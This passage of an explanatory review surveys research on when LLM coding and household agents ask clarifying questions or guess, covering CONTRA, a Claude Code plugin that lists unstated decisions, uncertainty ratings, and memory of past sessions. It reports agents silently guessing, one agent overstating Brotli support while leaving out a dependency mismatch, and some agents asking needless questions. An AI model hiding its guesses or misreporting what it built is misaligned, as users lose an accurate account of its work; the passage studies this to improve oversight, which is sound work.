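If Ben and Ann have equal scores and Ben was entered first, the programs for the first answer put Ann first and the programs for the second answer put Ben first, so the agent may ask about ties. The fourth step applies the principle that a question has no value if every answer leads to the same action.

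An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the original request and asks a question when their outputs differ. But a bug in one program can make the outputs differ even when the request is clear. Requiring two of three programs to produce the same output reduces that problem.

The researchers compared the methods using four models and up to five questions per problem. The table shows averages over the four models. Precision is the share of questions that matched a deleted detail not yet covered, and recall is the share of deleted details that the agent asked about. F1 combines the two in the same way as Ask-F1.

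| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42% | 19% | 25% |
| Two agents, from *Ask or Assume?* | 33% | 24% | 27% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% | 20% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 41% |

CONTRA did best on all three measures, but it still missed 62% of the deleted details. The two-agent method did only slightly better than the plain prompt, a much smaller advantage than it had on real software issues. These problems are short and have no project to explore, so the intent agent may have had too little information.

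The test also included 80 complete problems. When every system used the model Qwen3.8-27B, CONTRA and Claude Code each asked needless questions on 5% of these problems, and OpenHands did so on 32.5%. CONTRA found 21% of the deleted details, compared with 6% for Claude Code and 8% for OpenHands.

Better questions led to only slightly better programs. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised recall from 15% to 37%, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct programs rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The models may have guessed many of the deleted details correctly, or failed because of the remaining gaps.

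Writing six programs for every candidate question also takes a lot of computation. A faster version checks a question only when the model is about to ask it. This cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 hardly changed for three of the models but fell from 50% to 36% for Gemini.

### Reporting the guesses afterwards

The same team made a Claude Code plugin that looks for unstated decisions after the agent has finished. A second model reviews the request and the changed code without seeing the agent's report. The plugin lists what the request left open, what the agent chose and what else the user might have meant. For some choices, it writes an alternative version and a test that distinguishes the two.

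In one demonstration, a user asked a coding agent to support Brotli, a compression format. The agent reported that Brotli would work "when available" and updated the documentation. But Brotli needed a newer version of a supporting library than the project required, so some users wouldn't get it. The plugin's report listed this mismatch among five decisions for the developer to review. The run cost $0.70, including $0.47 for the coding.

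Across 40 tasks from real Python projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, 44% of which came only from the independent review. The plugin also raised, from 3% to 46%, the share of decisions in the agent's final replies that came with an account of what was missing, what the agent had chosen and an alternative. Some guesses the agent would have made silently thus became stated assumptions, but the experiment didn't measure whether developers read the reports or caught more mistakes because of them.

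### Separating two kinds of doubt

CONTRA's comparison works for programs that the software can run safely, not for an action such as placing an order. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, proposes a cheaper method that needs only a change to the prompt. Before each action, the agent rates its doubt about the request:

- 0 means that the request has exactly one correct interpretation.
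- 0.5 means that it leaves open at least one choice about which the user probably has a preference.
- 1 means that critical details are missing.

If the rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. The agent separately rates its confidence that the chosen action will help. A single confidence rating, like CURE's combined score for robots, wouldn't show whether the request was vague or the task was hard.

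Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1, on tasks in a simulated shop and a simulated household, rather than on coding. Half the tasks lacked a detail, such as a product's colour or the object to move. In the household, the tested method had an average F1 score for asking of 68%, compared with 39% for a prompt that asked for a single confidence rating. In the shop, the scores were 46% and 18%.

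These gains are less impressive than they look. Half the tasks were underspecified, so an agent that always asked would have had a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. The new method's F1 was barely higher than that in the household and much lower in the shop. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions about whether to ask, is a better measure. It averaged 68% in the household and 49% in the shop, the latter no better than random guessing.

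Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 made little difference, but raising it to 0.75 cut the average F1 to 50% in the household and 29% in the shop. The threshold doesn't take into account how much harm a wrong guess could do, as the cost rule would require.

The extra ratings may also distract the agent from its task. Across all tests, including some with no deliberate gaps, the average success rate was 28.6% with the single rating and 27.0% with the new method. In the failed runs Matsnev read, the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do. The agents were also overconfident under every prompt. Matsnev therefore recommends training models to make the distinction instead of prompting for it.

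Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, also separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the model's prediction. For agents that call software tools, they calculate uncertainty from the possible values of each field in a tool call. According to Matsnev, training with this approach raised a small model's accuracy in deciding whether to ask for clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%.

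### Remembering earlier answers

An agent could avoid some questions by remembering what the user meant in earlier sessions. For example, a request to "normalize" some data could mean rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, or expressing each value as a distance from the average. If the user chose the second meaning before, the agent could infer it now.

In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models solve more coding tasks when they can see a user's past sessions. They used 600 coding sessions from simulated users, each consistent in what they left unsaid. Twelve models attempted 300 of the tasks, with and without the text of five past sessions from the same user. Past sessions raised the share of tasks solved in the first reply by an average of 15.6 percentage points, and the share solved within eight turns by 6.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 improved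 the most on first replies, from 24.3% to 60.3%.

Some of this improvement did not depend on knowing the user. For three models, the researchers also supplied past sessions from other people. The table gives the share of tasks solved in the first reply.

| Past sessions supplied | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Other users' | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
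| Same user's | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| Same user's, after a check | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

For GPT-5.5, other people's sessions produced nearly all the gain. Without past sessions, it solved almost nothing in its first reply but 74% of the tasks within eight turns, so it probably tended to ask questions before writing any code. Other people's sessions may simply have led it to attempt the tasks sooner. GLM-5.2 benefited more from information about the particular user.

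In the last row, a second model checked whether the past sessions contained consistent evidence about the new request. If they did, it highlighted the most useful session. If not, it gave the assistant a description of what was still unclear. This raised first-reply success for all three models and changed eventual success by at most one percentage point. Two general-purpose memory systems, which extract facts or write notes from past sessions, mostly did worse than supplying the full text of those sessions.

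The simulated users never changed their habits, so the experiment can't show what happens when a remembered preference goes out of date. A developer commenting on the Hugging Face page for *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* warned that preferences change as a project evolves and that "stale memory is worse than no memory". Course slides from UT Austin also warn that outdated saved instructions mislead every later session, and advise deleting them. Both are opinions, but the danger is plausible because an agent that trusts an old answer has no reason to ask again.

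An agent could reduce the risk by stating the preference it has applied, so that the user can correct it. That isn't enough for a deletion, though. If "the old branch" meant the login branch last month, the agent should still confirm the name before deleting a branch today.

### Why agents may have learned to guess

Several researchers and developers suspect that ordinary training teaches coding agents to guess. Edwards and Schuster describe current agents as "largely optimized for autonomous execution". *The Silent Guessing Problem* (2026), a blog post, blames system prompts that favour action and training that rewards completed tasks. These are conjectures, since the experiments described here didn't vary a commercial coding agent's training.

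Suppose a model earns one point in training if its code passes the tests, and nobody is there to answer questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing. Training would then favour even unlikely guesses over asking. But if a simulated user answered questions, and an answer raised the chance of success to 80%, asking would earn 0.8 points on average. With no penalty for questions, the model might learn to ask too many.

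Companies don't necessarily train only for completion. Anthropic, for one, says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

Training examples may matter too. If most of them pair a complete request with finished code, few show a programmer responding with a question. Fang and colleagues describe ClarifyCoder, a system that addresses this by training models on artificial examples in which the right response is to ask. They also found that coding skill doesn't carry over to clarification. Training that emphasised coding and neglected clarification could explain this, but there could be other causes.

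CLARITI provides some evidence that examples alone aren't enough to teach agents to ask good questions. After learning from 3,000 examples, it raised the success rate by less than two percentage points, often because it asked generic questions or asked about things the issue already stated. Adding rewards for good questions raised the success rate another 12.6 points. Rewards for asking also helped Elfeki and colleagues' coding model and Ramrakhya and colleagues' household robot. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes a similar reward for agents that use software tools, based on how much a question reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. These results show that training can improve questions, but they don't show that ordinary training caused agents to guess.

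Instructions matter as well as training. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, stronger instructions about asking questions sharply raised GPT-5.5's pass rate, so the model could already ask useful questions but rarely did under the default settings.
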